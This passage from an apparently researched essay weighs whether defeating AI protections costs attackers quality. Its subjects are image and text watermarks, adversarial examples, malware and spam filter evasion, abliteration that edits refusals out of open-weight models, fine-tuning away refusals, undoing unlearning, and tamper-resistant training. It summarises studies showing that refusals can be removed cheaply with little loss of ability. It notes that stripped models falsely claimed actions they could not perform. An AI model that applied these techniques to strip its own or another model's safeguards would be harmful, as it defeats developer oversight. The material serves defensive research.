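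Journalists who tried to defeat the watermark by hand had less success. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title, and *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French account of the same test, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression. The watermark has also worked outside tests. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how it identified a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell as AI-generated, even after people had screenshotted the picture and shared it on several platforms. The account doesn't suggest that anyone had tried to remove the watermark.

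*Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible marks from its AI-generated content while keeping the invisible SynthID watermark. Viewers who see no label therefore have to check for SynthID. The Next Web reports that anyone can now do so by asking one of Google's Gemini models or by using a public tool from OpenAI, which adopted SynthID in May.

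Attackers can use the same checks. Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker to work without access to a detector because companies kept their detectors private at the time, and they noted that watermarks are more vulnerable when anyone can query a detector. An attacker who can check the result can try several attacks, starting with the gentlest, and stop once the watermark is no longer detectable. The average damage from a fixed attack would then overstate the loss of image quality this attacker has to accept. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as a possible defence.

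Many attackers won't need to remove a watermark, because SynthID marks only pictures from companies that take part, and a free image model can produce a convincing unmarked fake. As with watermarked essays, removing the mark is worth the trouble only if the marked version suits the attacker's purpose better than an unmarked one.

### What European law requires

From August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a form that a machine can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, and "robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies must consider the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require that removing a mark spoil the content.

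A company therefore has to keep up with what is feasible, but it doesn't have to show that its watermark is strong in the sense of Zhang and colleagues' theorem about text. A watermark that fails after ordinary cropping would be hard to defend when SynthID survives it. Regeneration is a harder case, because a company could argue that no invisible watermark reliably withstands it. That argument would weaken if a watermark like VINE, but without the fault at its edges, resisted image models at a reasonable cost.

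The EU has also drawn up a code of practice on marking AI content. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) expects the code's commitments to lead to free checking services for everyone in the EU. Such a service would help the public recognise AI-generated content, but would also give attackers the feedback that UnMarker works without.

The allowance for different types of content matters most for text. Goedecke points out that a picture has room to hide a mark in noise the eye can't see, whereas readers can see every change to a sentence. Companies are still preparing to mark text. Bergmann (2026) reports in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their writing through small changes in word choice. Under the Act, such a watermark is acceptable even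 if it is much easier to remove than one in a picture, provided that nothing better is feasible.

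## Asking what the attacker needs: visible adversarial perturbations

Attackers can make invisible changes to a picture, just as companies do when they add watermarks. They might use an adversarial perturbation to make an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, label a photograph of a cat as a dog.

Some researchers train models that small changes to a picture can't fool. An attacker would then need larger changes, which might be visible to people or ruin the picture. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker needs the picture for.

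### How large a change counts as small

Researchers usually limit how far an attacker may change each number in a picture. If x is the original list of numbers and δ is the list of changes, the attacked picture is x + δ, and the limit is

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A common choice for ε is 8/255. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Even if the attacker changes every number in the picture, the change usually looks like faint noise or goes unnoticed.

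A limit like this is a poor measure of what people see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change for most pictures.

### Why visible changes might protect a model

The main defence is *adversarial training*. Developers repeatedly search within the limit for the perturbation that most increases the model's error, then train the model to give the right answer despite it. If this worked perfectly, an attacker would have to exceed the limit.

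A defender might then claim that somebody would see the change and stop the attack. That is an argument about monitoring, whereas the degradation argument is that the picture would no longer show what the attacker wanted it to.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple mathematical example that helps explain why fooling a robust model might require changing the content. Suppose each picture has one strong feature that points to the right category 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly better than chance. A model that averages the weak features can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker who pushes every weak feature slightly the wrong way can reduce its accuracy to below 1%. A model that relies only on the strong feature is right 95% of the time, even when an attacker makes small changes. To fool it,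 the attacker has to change the strong feature itself, such as the shape of a cat's ears.

They proved that no model can avoid this trade-off in their example. If a model gets a fraction e of ordinary pictures wrong, and the strong feature is right with probability p, its accuracy under attack is at most

e × p / (1 − p)

When p is 95%, a model that gets 1% of ordinary pictures wrong can be at most 19% accurate under attack. Protecting the model against attack therefore makes it less accurate for ordinary users.

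Tsipras and colleagues also attacked models using real pictures. Against ordinary models, the attacked pictures looked like noisy copies of the originals. Against robust models, they often looked like pictures from another category. However, these attacks made much larger changes than the models had been trained against. For one set of small photographs, the models were trained with a limit of 4/255, while the attacks could change each pixel value by about 32/255. The pictures therefore don't show that every successful attack on a robust model has to do this much damage.

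### Attacks that also fool people

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as horses, ships and frogs. Their best model, which set a record at the time, was 93.68% accurate on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under a standard set of four attacks, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures.

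Three members of the team and GPT-4, a model that can interpret pictures, then tried to label those 2,629 pictures. The people also labelled the original versions, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 pictures no longer clearly showed the correct object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object from another category, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

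This is the best evidence that fooling a robust model can spoil a picture. But the other 1,902 pictures, or 72% of the model's mistakes, were still recognisable, so someone who wanted to fool the model without spoiling the picture could have used one of those. The attacks also weren't designed to keep the pictures recognisable, and an attacker who tried to might have succeeded more often. There were few judges, most of them the researchers themselves, and tiny photographs like these are easier to make ambiguous than large ones.

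Progress in AI could favour the defender here, unlike with jailbreaks and watermark removal. If a model made only the mistakes that people make, any perturbation that fooled it would also fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, close to the 90.46% they estimated for people. But they calculated that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. They concluded that developers needed better training methods and model designs, not just larger models and more data.

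GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the 2,629 pictures correctly, compared with about 64% for people on average, even though the attacks targeted a different model. This suggests that a general model that handles both pictures and text doesn't automatically label attacked pictures as well as people do. GPT-4 didn't label the originals, though, so some of its mistakes may have been unrelated to the attacks. It is also old by late-2026 standards.

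### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues objected that most attackers don't need their changes to be invisible. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no convincing example. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, but can usually use an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

In one well-known experiment, researchers put clearly visible stickers on stop signs so that a model of the kind used in self-driving cars would misread the signs. Gilmer and colleagues write that someone who wants to cause a crash could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of AI. A model that could be fooled only by visible stickers would therefore do little to stop this attacker. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows signs over.

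Other researchers printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), the designers kept the colours smooth so that the frames would pass as real glasses. The frames don't make the wearer look like the other person to a human, so a guard who compares faces could still catch the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker would do better with a high-quality mask that fools both the guard and the system. If no guard is present, the attacker can wear anything that works, however strange it looks.

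A change can also be obvious without spoiling the content. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence at the time for a model that reads handwritten digits. When they altered only the background, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the model, typically within about six tries. Both changes were far larger than the defence allowed for, but anyone could still read the digits.

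An attacker who can use any picture of a certain kind can try unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it can increase the model's errors on unaltered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' robust model gets about 6% of them wrong, while the best ordinary models get almost none wrong.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, saw that trade-off differently. He argued that the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A robust model might make more mistakes overall but fewer that an attacker can exploit reliably. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A company therefore needs to know how often it faces such attacks before it accepts a less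 accurate model.

### Programs that must still run

Malware authors face a stricter limit than attackers who alter images, because one wrong instruction can stop a program from working, while a person can recognise a cat even in a badly damaged photograph. A classifier may flag a malicious program because of what it contains, but a disguised version is useless if it no longer runs or does its job.

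Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on such an attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, the program must still work as before, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code. The researchers then used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to test whether these constraints protect a well-known classifier for Android malware.

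Their attack added code from harmless apps and left the malicious code unchanged. Every disguised app they produced got past both the classifier and a version its designers had strengthened against such attacks. Disguising an app usually took less than 100 seconds. These results leave out apps where bugs in the researchers' software stopped the attack. The researchers checked only that the disguised apps installed and started, though the way they added the code should have kept the rest of each app working.

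The attacker does need a working program, but this requirement didn't protect the classifier, because the attack could easily meet it. An earlier attack had broken most of the apps it changed. A defender who had tested only that attack could have concluded that disguising malware usually ruins it, when the damage came from that attack's method. Research on disguises that keep an app working has continued, for example in *DroidBreaker* (2026).

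A classifier could make the attacker's constraint more useful by never treating an added feature as a sign of innocence. Adding harmless code would then achieve nothing, so the attacker would have to remove or rewrite something the malware needs. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier classifier of this type, for Windows malware, raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also suspected that an attacker might evade such a classifier by putting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app.

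### Putting a price on each change

Researchers who studied spam had already found a way to describe attackers who care about some changes more than others. A spammer can get an email past a filter by rewording it, but the new version may sell less. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave each change a price and assumed that the spammer would look for the cheapest set of changes that fools the filter. The spammer sends the altered email only if

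W < ΔU

W is the total price of the changes, including any lost sales, and ΔU is what the spammer gains by getting the email through.

The test used 481 spam emails. The spammer gained 20 units for each delivered email and lost one for each changed word, so an email was worth changing only if it needed fewer than 20 changes. The filter missed 94 of the emails before any changes. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add harmless words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A filter designed to account for the spammer's strategy missed 93 in the first case and 164 in the second.

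The new filter did well partly because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that it had access to the spammer's strategy and the penalty the spammer faced for each change to an email. They also chose the penalties themselves, without measuring how many sales a reworded email would lose. Adding words leaves the sales pitch intact, so the real penalty might be much lower than one unit per word. When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other in the word-adding version, neither settled on a final strategy, and the filter's performance swung back and forth.

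Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured the price from the email that makes the best sales pitch. If xᵢ* records whether word i appears in that email, and xᵢ records whether it appears in the altered one, the cost is

cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

The weight aᵢ is the cost of changing that word. Removing the product's name, for example, would probably cost more than removing most other words. Suppose the spammer can get past the filter either by removing the name, at a cost of 10, or by changing six other words, at a cost of 1 each. The spammer will change the six words, for a total cost of 6. Lowd and Meek use the term *minimal adversarial cost* for the lowest cost of any version that gets past the filter. A defender who makes a degradation argument needs to show that this cost is high.

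Their attacker didn't know how the filter worked and could only send test emails to see which ones it blocked. Against two filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages, the attacker typically had to change between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words to choose from. More than half of the disguised emails were within 17% of the minimum number of word changes. But finding the changes typically took thousands of test emails, and sometimes over 100,000, so a limit on testing might have protected the filters better than the damage to the sales pitch. The experiment counted every word change equally, so it didn't measure how much worse the emails would sell.

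### Who would notice, and would the attacker care?

It is hard to quantify how much an attacker loses by degrading a picture or a voice recording, but a defender can start by asking who would notice the damage and whether the attacker would care. The table applies these questions to malware and to four other situations that Gilmer and colleagues discuss.

| Attack | Who would notice? | Would the attacker care? |
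|---|---|---|
| Altering a pirated boxing broadcast to get past a copyright filter | The viewers, who want it to get through | Only if the fight became unpleasant to watch |
| Altering an intimate picture of someone to get past a social network's filter | Other users of the network | Only if they reported it quickly or couldn't recognise the person |
| Playing a disguised command to a voice assistant | Anyone in the room | Only if they could stop it in time |
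| Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face | Nobody | No |
| Disguising malware | The attacker, if the program fails | Yes |

If only a bystander would object, as with the voice assistant, the defender needs evidence that someone will be there and will act. If the damage would defeat the attacker's own purpose, the defender has to show that the attacker has no easy way to avoid it. For the boxing match, the defender would have to show that every change that gets past the filter makes people stop watching. But viewers already put up with cropped pictures and recordings of a television screen.

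## Checking whether protection and capability can be separated: open model weights

The disguised Android malware kept working because the attack added harmless code and left the malicious part alone. Similarly, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model wants to remove its refusals and leave the rest intact. They can do this with little other damage if refusal has its own part of the weights, but they will lose some useful abilities if those depend on the same weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so developers can't look up which is the case for their model. They have to remove the protection themselves and measure how the model's other abilities change.

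### Editing out refusals

As a language model processes text, its layers pass along lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that refusal depends on one *direction*, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers. Suppressing the pattern made chat models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Abliteration uses this finding to edit a model's weights so that the model no longer produces the pattern. It requires a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics processor, but no further training.

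In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 4,095 others. The model loses a useful ability only to the extent that the ability depended on the removed direction. But as Young (2026) explains in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the direction an attacker estimates from examples also includes part of the model's normal activity on harmless requests, which may be one reason some edits do damage.

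Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven sets of refusals, found that the directions differed, and reported that some components of refusal remained after ablation. That could make refusals harder to remove completely, but removal would do more damage only if useful abilities also depended on the extra directions.

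### What abliteration costs

The damage varies widely with the software. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four abliteration programs on models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Changes in grade-school mathematics scores ranged from +1.5 to −18.8 percentage points, depending on the program and the model. In the worst case, a model went from solving about 71% of the problems to 52%. Two of the programs lowered scores by only 0.1 and 0.3 points on average across three models, less than the margin of error, though these averages are rough because few of the models had complete benchmark results. An attacker who can choose among programs has no reason to use the one that lowered a score by 18.8 points.

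Young's 2026 study is larger, covering ten models, most with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and 42 edited versions of them. The edited models' scores, averaged over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Differences of a point or two are within the noise.

Some of these losses may be small because the edits were cautious. On average, the edited models still refused about 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 80% for the originals, according to an AI judge. Young also tested eight abliterated models published by other people. Four of them refused less often than any of the study's own edits of the same model, yet their average scores stayed within a point of the originals'. One of the four, an edit of Qwen3.8-27B, refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts.

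One method left Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, refusing only 0.6% of harmful prompts, and that edit is among the 42 that lost at most 4.2 points. The model's design lets part of the refusal pattern survive an ordinary edit. When Young corrected a different edit for this, refusals fell by a further 20 points, but the average score dropped by 21.4 points and one programming score by 53. A defender who saw only this second result could have wrongly concluded that refusal and ability can't be separated in this model.

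Abliteration can even make a model more useful. Safety training makes models refuse some harmless requests, and 41 of the 42 edited versions refused them significantly less often.

People who make these edits usually check for damage by measuring how much the edit changes the model's probabilities for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts. Across 56 edited models, Young found almost no correlation (−0.03) between this measure and the change in ability. Comparing probabilities over whole answers worked better, with a correlation of −0.48. The two largest losses of ability, including the one on Gemma-4-31B, came from edits that had passed the first-token check. Defenders who cite that check as evidence of damage could be badly wrong, as could attackers who rely on it to rule damage out.

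### Are newer models harder to edit?

Young tested whether newer safety training ties refusal more closely to the rest of what a model does. The test used five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family, and compared how much refusal was left after the same limited effort to remove it. With edits based on directions, the newer model kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. With a newer method that doesn't look for a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more.

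Repeating an edit with a different random starting point typically changed the refusal rate by about 9 points, so many of these differences could be chance. The clearest exception was the 37-point rise in the OLMo family. Refusals were harder to remove from the newer model with a fixed budget and a particular method, but someone had already published an edited version that refused only 0.7% of the harmful prompts.

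### Further training instead of an edit

An attacker can also train the refusals away. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared abliteration on two models with fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers and with reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge rewards harmful answers that the model generates. All three methods made the models comply with nearly all harmful requests. The table shows the models' average accuracy, in per cent, on five tests of science and common sense.

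| Model | Original | Abliteration | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

Fine-tuning did the most damage, lowering Llama's average by 18 points. But Nikolić and colleagues had fine-tuned refusals away with almost no jailbreak tax, so the damage probably depends on the examples and on how long the training continues. Either way, the other two methods were available and did less damage.

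Reinforcement learning did damage that these scores don't measure. The models produced false claims of having carried out actions that were impossible for them, and made up information about things that don't exist. For an attacker who can't check the answers, that could matter more than a few points on a benchmark. But an attacker could repair this damage. Kabir and Tiganj greatly reduced it with some targeted training, without bringing back the refusals or lowering general ability.

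### Changes in judgement

Benchmarks of ability can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their abliterated versions predict whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall, over 18 weeks and with five attempts at each prediction. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. None of the four models predicted well, but the abliterated ones predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. Their stated confidence fell very slightly in one family and rose clearly in the other.

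Fafuła had to discard a first run because the abliterated version of one model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. Fafuła then repeated the whole run with the right file. A tester who hadn't noticed the problem would have attributed the file's effects to abliteration.

The shift in judgement is a loss only for some people. It might matter a lot to someone who runs an abliterated model as an agent and lets it make decisions, but someone who wants a dangerous recipe has little reason to care whether the model has become optimistic about shares.

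### Unlearning and its two losses

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals to get at it. With unlearning, developers try to remove the knowledge as well. In 2024, Li and colleagues published a test of unlearning, WMDP, and a method for it, RMU. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. RMU trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations in a random direction, while activations for other text stay close to what they were.

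Unlearning can deprive users of neighbouring knowledge that is removed along with the target, such as the ordinary biology a student needs. This loss doesn't deter attackers. What deters them is the text, time and computing power they need to restore what the developer removed. A model's low biology scores don't measure how quickly the knowledge would return, though they can make the removal look thorough.

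The usual tests can miss both side effects and incomplete forgetting. Developers often check for side effects with MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, most of them far from the one they removed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that safe knowledge closely related to the target can degrade severely while the overall MMLU score stays high. Tests of forgetting mostly use plain questions. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model that passes them may still reveal the material it was meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role.

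The multiple-choice format also lets a model beat chance without knowing the biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

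Researchers soon restored what RMU and similar methods had removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that did this by fine-tuning on the unwanted subject, jailbreaking, rewording the questions, and even fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues say it usually takes a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. They also took models treated with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly stopped working, so an attacker wouldn't have needed any dangerous text.

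### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that separates what a model does from what it could easily relearn. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly the same outputs in both languages, so that by any behavioural test the bilingual model had lost its Korean.

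When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. Training on outputs had changed how the model used its Korean, but enough of it remained in the weights to speed up relearning. They got the same result with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

They also trained a new model from random weights to imitate the oracle. Its behaviour matched the oracle's too, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. It had been trained only to copy a model that had never learned Korean, so its weights held no remnants of earlier knowledge of the language.

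This suggested a way to make unlearning last. A developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the resulting model into a fresh student. The student copies the teacher's behaviour, including its apparent ignorance, but not the suppressed knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights. In some of the tests, the students resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted material.

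Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β is the scale of the noise, and α is how much of the old model the developer gives up. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Distillation then restores the useful abilities. The more damage the developer did, the more slowly the unwanted ability returned and the more computing the repair took. At its strongest, the method produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing and labels on only 0.01% of the training text.

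The method reduced capability more in a realistic test, lowering Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by an average of 4.88% with WMDP as the target. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. A company with the full data and more computing power might do better, but these experiments don't show that.

### Leaving the knowledge out

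The most direct way to keep knowledge out of the weights is to never train on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they couldn't compare the answer choices.

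The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers related to the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training had resisted. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge either.

The attack still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train such a model. The experiment shows that the models withstand an attack of at least this size, but an attacker with more relevant text could continue for longer. The models were also weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP biology. This makes it harder to say how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

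Filtering mostly works by raising C(a), the cost of the attack in the earlier inequality. Removing refusals uncovers capabilities the model already has, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to find the missing material, judge whether it is correct and teach it to the model. A novice may be unable to do this, and an expert who can may not need the model's help.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology, the closest neighbouring subject, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered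 model could reach the same level in medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The figure of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text without any medicine in it. It doesn't measure an attacker's effort, because an attacker would use medical text. When Rathi and Radford tried this, restoring a model trained with their best filter took 13 times as many tokens as restoring one treated with RMU. Restoring a model trained with a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many.

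This is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. Rathi and Radford measured how well it predicted the words of medical articles, and a model can improve at that partly by learning how such articles are written. Question answering is the more relevant measure because an attacker cares about the answers.

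### Giving dangerous knowledge its own place

Filters make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a biology classifier that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They therefore kept the unwanted text in the training data and steered its effects into a reserved part of the model, which they deleted afterwards. When the classifier missed a document, much of what the model learned from it still ended up in the reserved part.

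The test used a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Training took about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The developer pays for this and may pass the cost on to users.

Abliteration removes refusal easily because refusal is fairly separate from everything else in the model. These developers use the same property for protection, making dangerous knowledge separate on purpose so that they can remove it before anyone downloads the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this approach with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could keep a module for trusted users and leave it out for others. Removing a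 module also withstood malicious fine-tuning better than unlearning did.

The largest model in that study has 5 billion parameters. That is several times more than in the other 2026 experiments on removing knowledge, but far fewer than in the models of about 30 billion in Young's abliteration tests. The evidence that refusals can be removed with little effort therefore covers much larger models than the evidence that models do not regain missing knowledge.

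### Suppression during training

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows most clearly that the two losses from unlearning can be separated. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during training, used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at medicine. The table compares four approaches on models with about a billion parameters. The second column shows how much worse the model became at predicting correct answers to biology questions, compared with a model trained on everything. The third shows how many tokens of medical text were needed to return the model to the unfiltered model's level on medical articles.

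| Approach | Harm to biology (rise in prediction error) | Tokens needed to restore medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU reduced the model's biology performance the most but gave very little protection. Suppression during training did about half as much harm, and attacking it took twenty times the resources needed against filtering alone. A developer who judged these methods by how much the model's performance fell would have wrongly chosen RMU.

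The advantage of suppression also grew with model size. Undoing it took 3 times as much text as undoing filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. That is encouraging for defenders, but the amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel, and two million is about twenty of them. The larger models had also been trained on far more text, so the amount needed to undo suppression fell as a share of the original training text, from about 0.017% in the smallest model to 0.010% in the largest.

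These token counts are far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery the same way as Rathi and Radford, so some of the apparent recovery may again come from the model adapting to medical prose. When they tested the models on medical questions instead, the suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one at the end of the attack, but it was no better protected than a model trained with words and phrases filtered out.

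### Supplying what is missing

An attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of adding it to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions and a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Circuit breaking made the models fail even when given the passage, so a developer could combine it with filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

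O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it, in which case the model adds little. This is fair for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the passage. The argument is less reassuring when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds into a plan. As models get better at working from documents, what their developers left out of the training data should matter less.

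Filtering also protects only the filtered model. If even one developer releases an open model of similar ability without filtering, an attacker can use that model and has no reason to attack the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues published their own unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that researchers could compare them, and anyone who wanted the biology knowledge that filtering removes would download the unfiltered model.

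## Building a loss into the model

Abliteration usually leaves a model's other abilities nearly intact, so developers who want removing refusals to damage the model have to build that damage in, as shops do with tags that spill ink on clothes when forced off. The designer decides what triggers the damage, and attackers will look for a way to remove the protection without triggering it.

### Watermarks tied to a model's main task

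An owner can mark a classifier by training it to give secret, unusual answers to a few special inputs, and can later use those inputs to recognise a stolen copy. If the classifier handles them with weights that do little else, a thief can remove the mark without making the classifier less useful. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *entangled* watermarks to prevent this. They trained classifiers to process the special inputs in much the same way as ordinary ones, so that the same weights served both. Removing the mark would make the classifier less accurate at its main task.

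Watermarking text from an open-weight model is harder. KGW changes the model's scores during generation, and anyone who runs the model can skip that step. The developer therefore has to put the watermark into the weights. Christ and colleagues did this in 2024 by adding random noise to the numbers in the final layer that make each token more or less likely. They proved that, under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows, nobody can remove the watermark without lowering the quality of the text. An attacker who doesn't know which tokens the noise favours has to hide it with more noise, which also disrupts the model's choice of words.

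The assumption about the attacker's knowledge may not hold. As Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, point out, the noise always favours the same tokens, like a green list that never changes, and attackers can work out such a list. Their own watermark changes the final layer so that the favoured tokens depend on the meaning of the preceding text. The detector compares the probabilities that the marked and original models give to each of a text's T tokens:

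score = (1/T) Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

Text from the marked model tends to score higher because it contains more of the favoured tokens. Bakshi and colleagues report that the detector caught at least 99% of marked texts while flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The developer has to keep the original final layer private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the watermark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

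Bakshi and colleagues found their watermark harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier watermarks. But they cite a 2025 paper in which Gloaguen and colleagues found that no existing watermark for open weights stayed detectable after routine changes such as compressing the model, merging it with another or fine-tuning it. People make these changes because the model still works well afterwards, so an attacker who removed a watermark this way would lose little.

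### Training against simulated attacks

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which can still learn harmless tasks but get stuck when someone trains them on a harmful one. According to Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, the resulting models remained vulnerable to more intensive training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed the idea for modern language models. Their method, TAR, begins with a model whose dangerous knowledge they have already suppressed, and then repeats three steps:

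1. It runs a short simulated attack on the model, typically 64 steps of fine-tuning on a dangerous subject.
2. It measures how much of the dangerous ability has come back.
3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would recover less, while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_danger(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_ordinary(θ)

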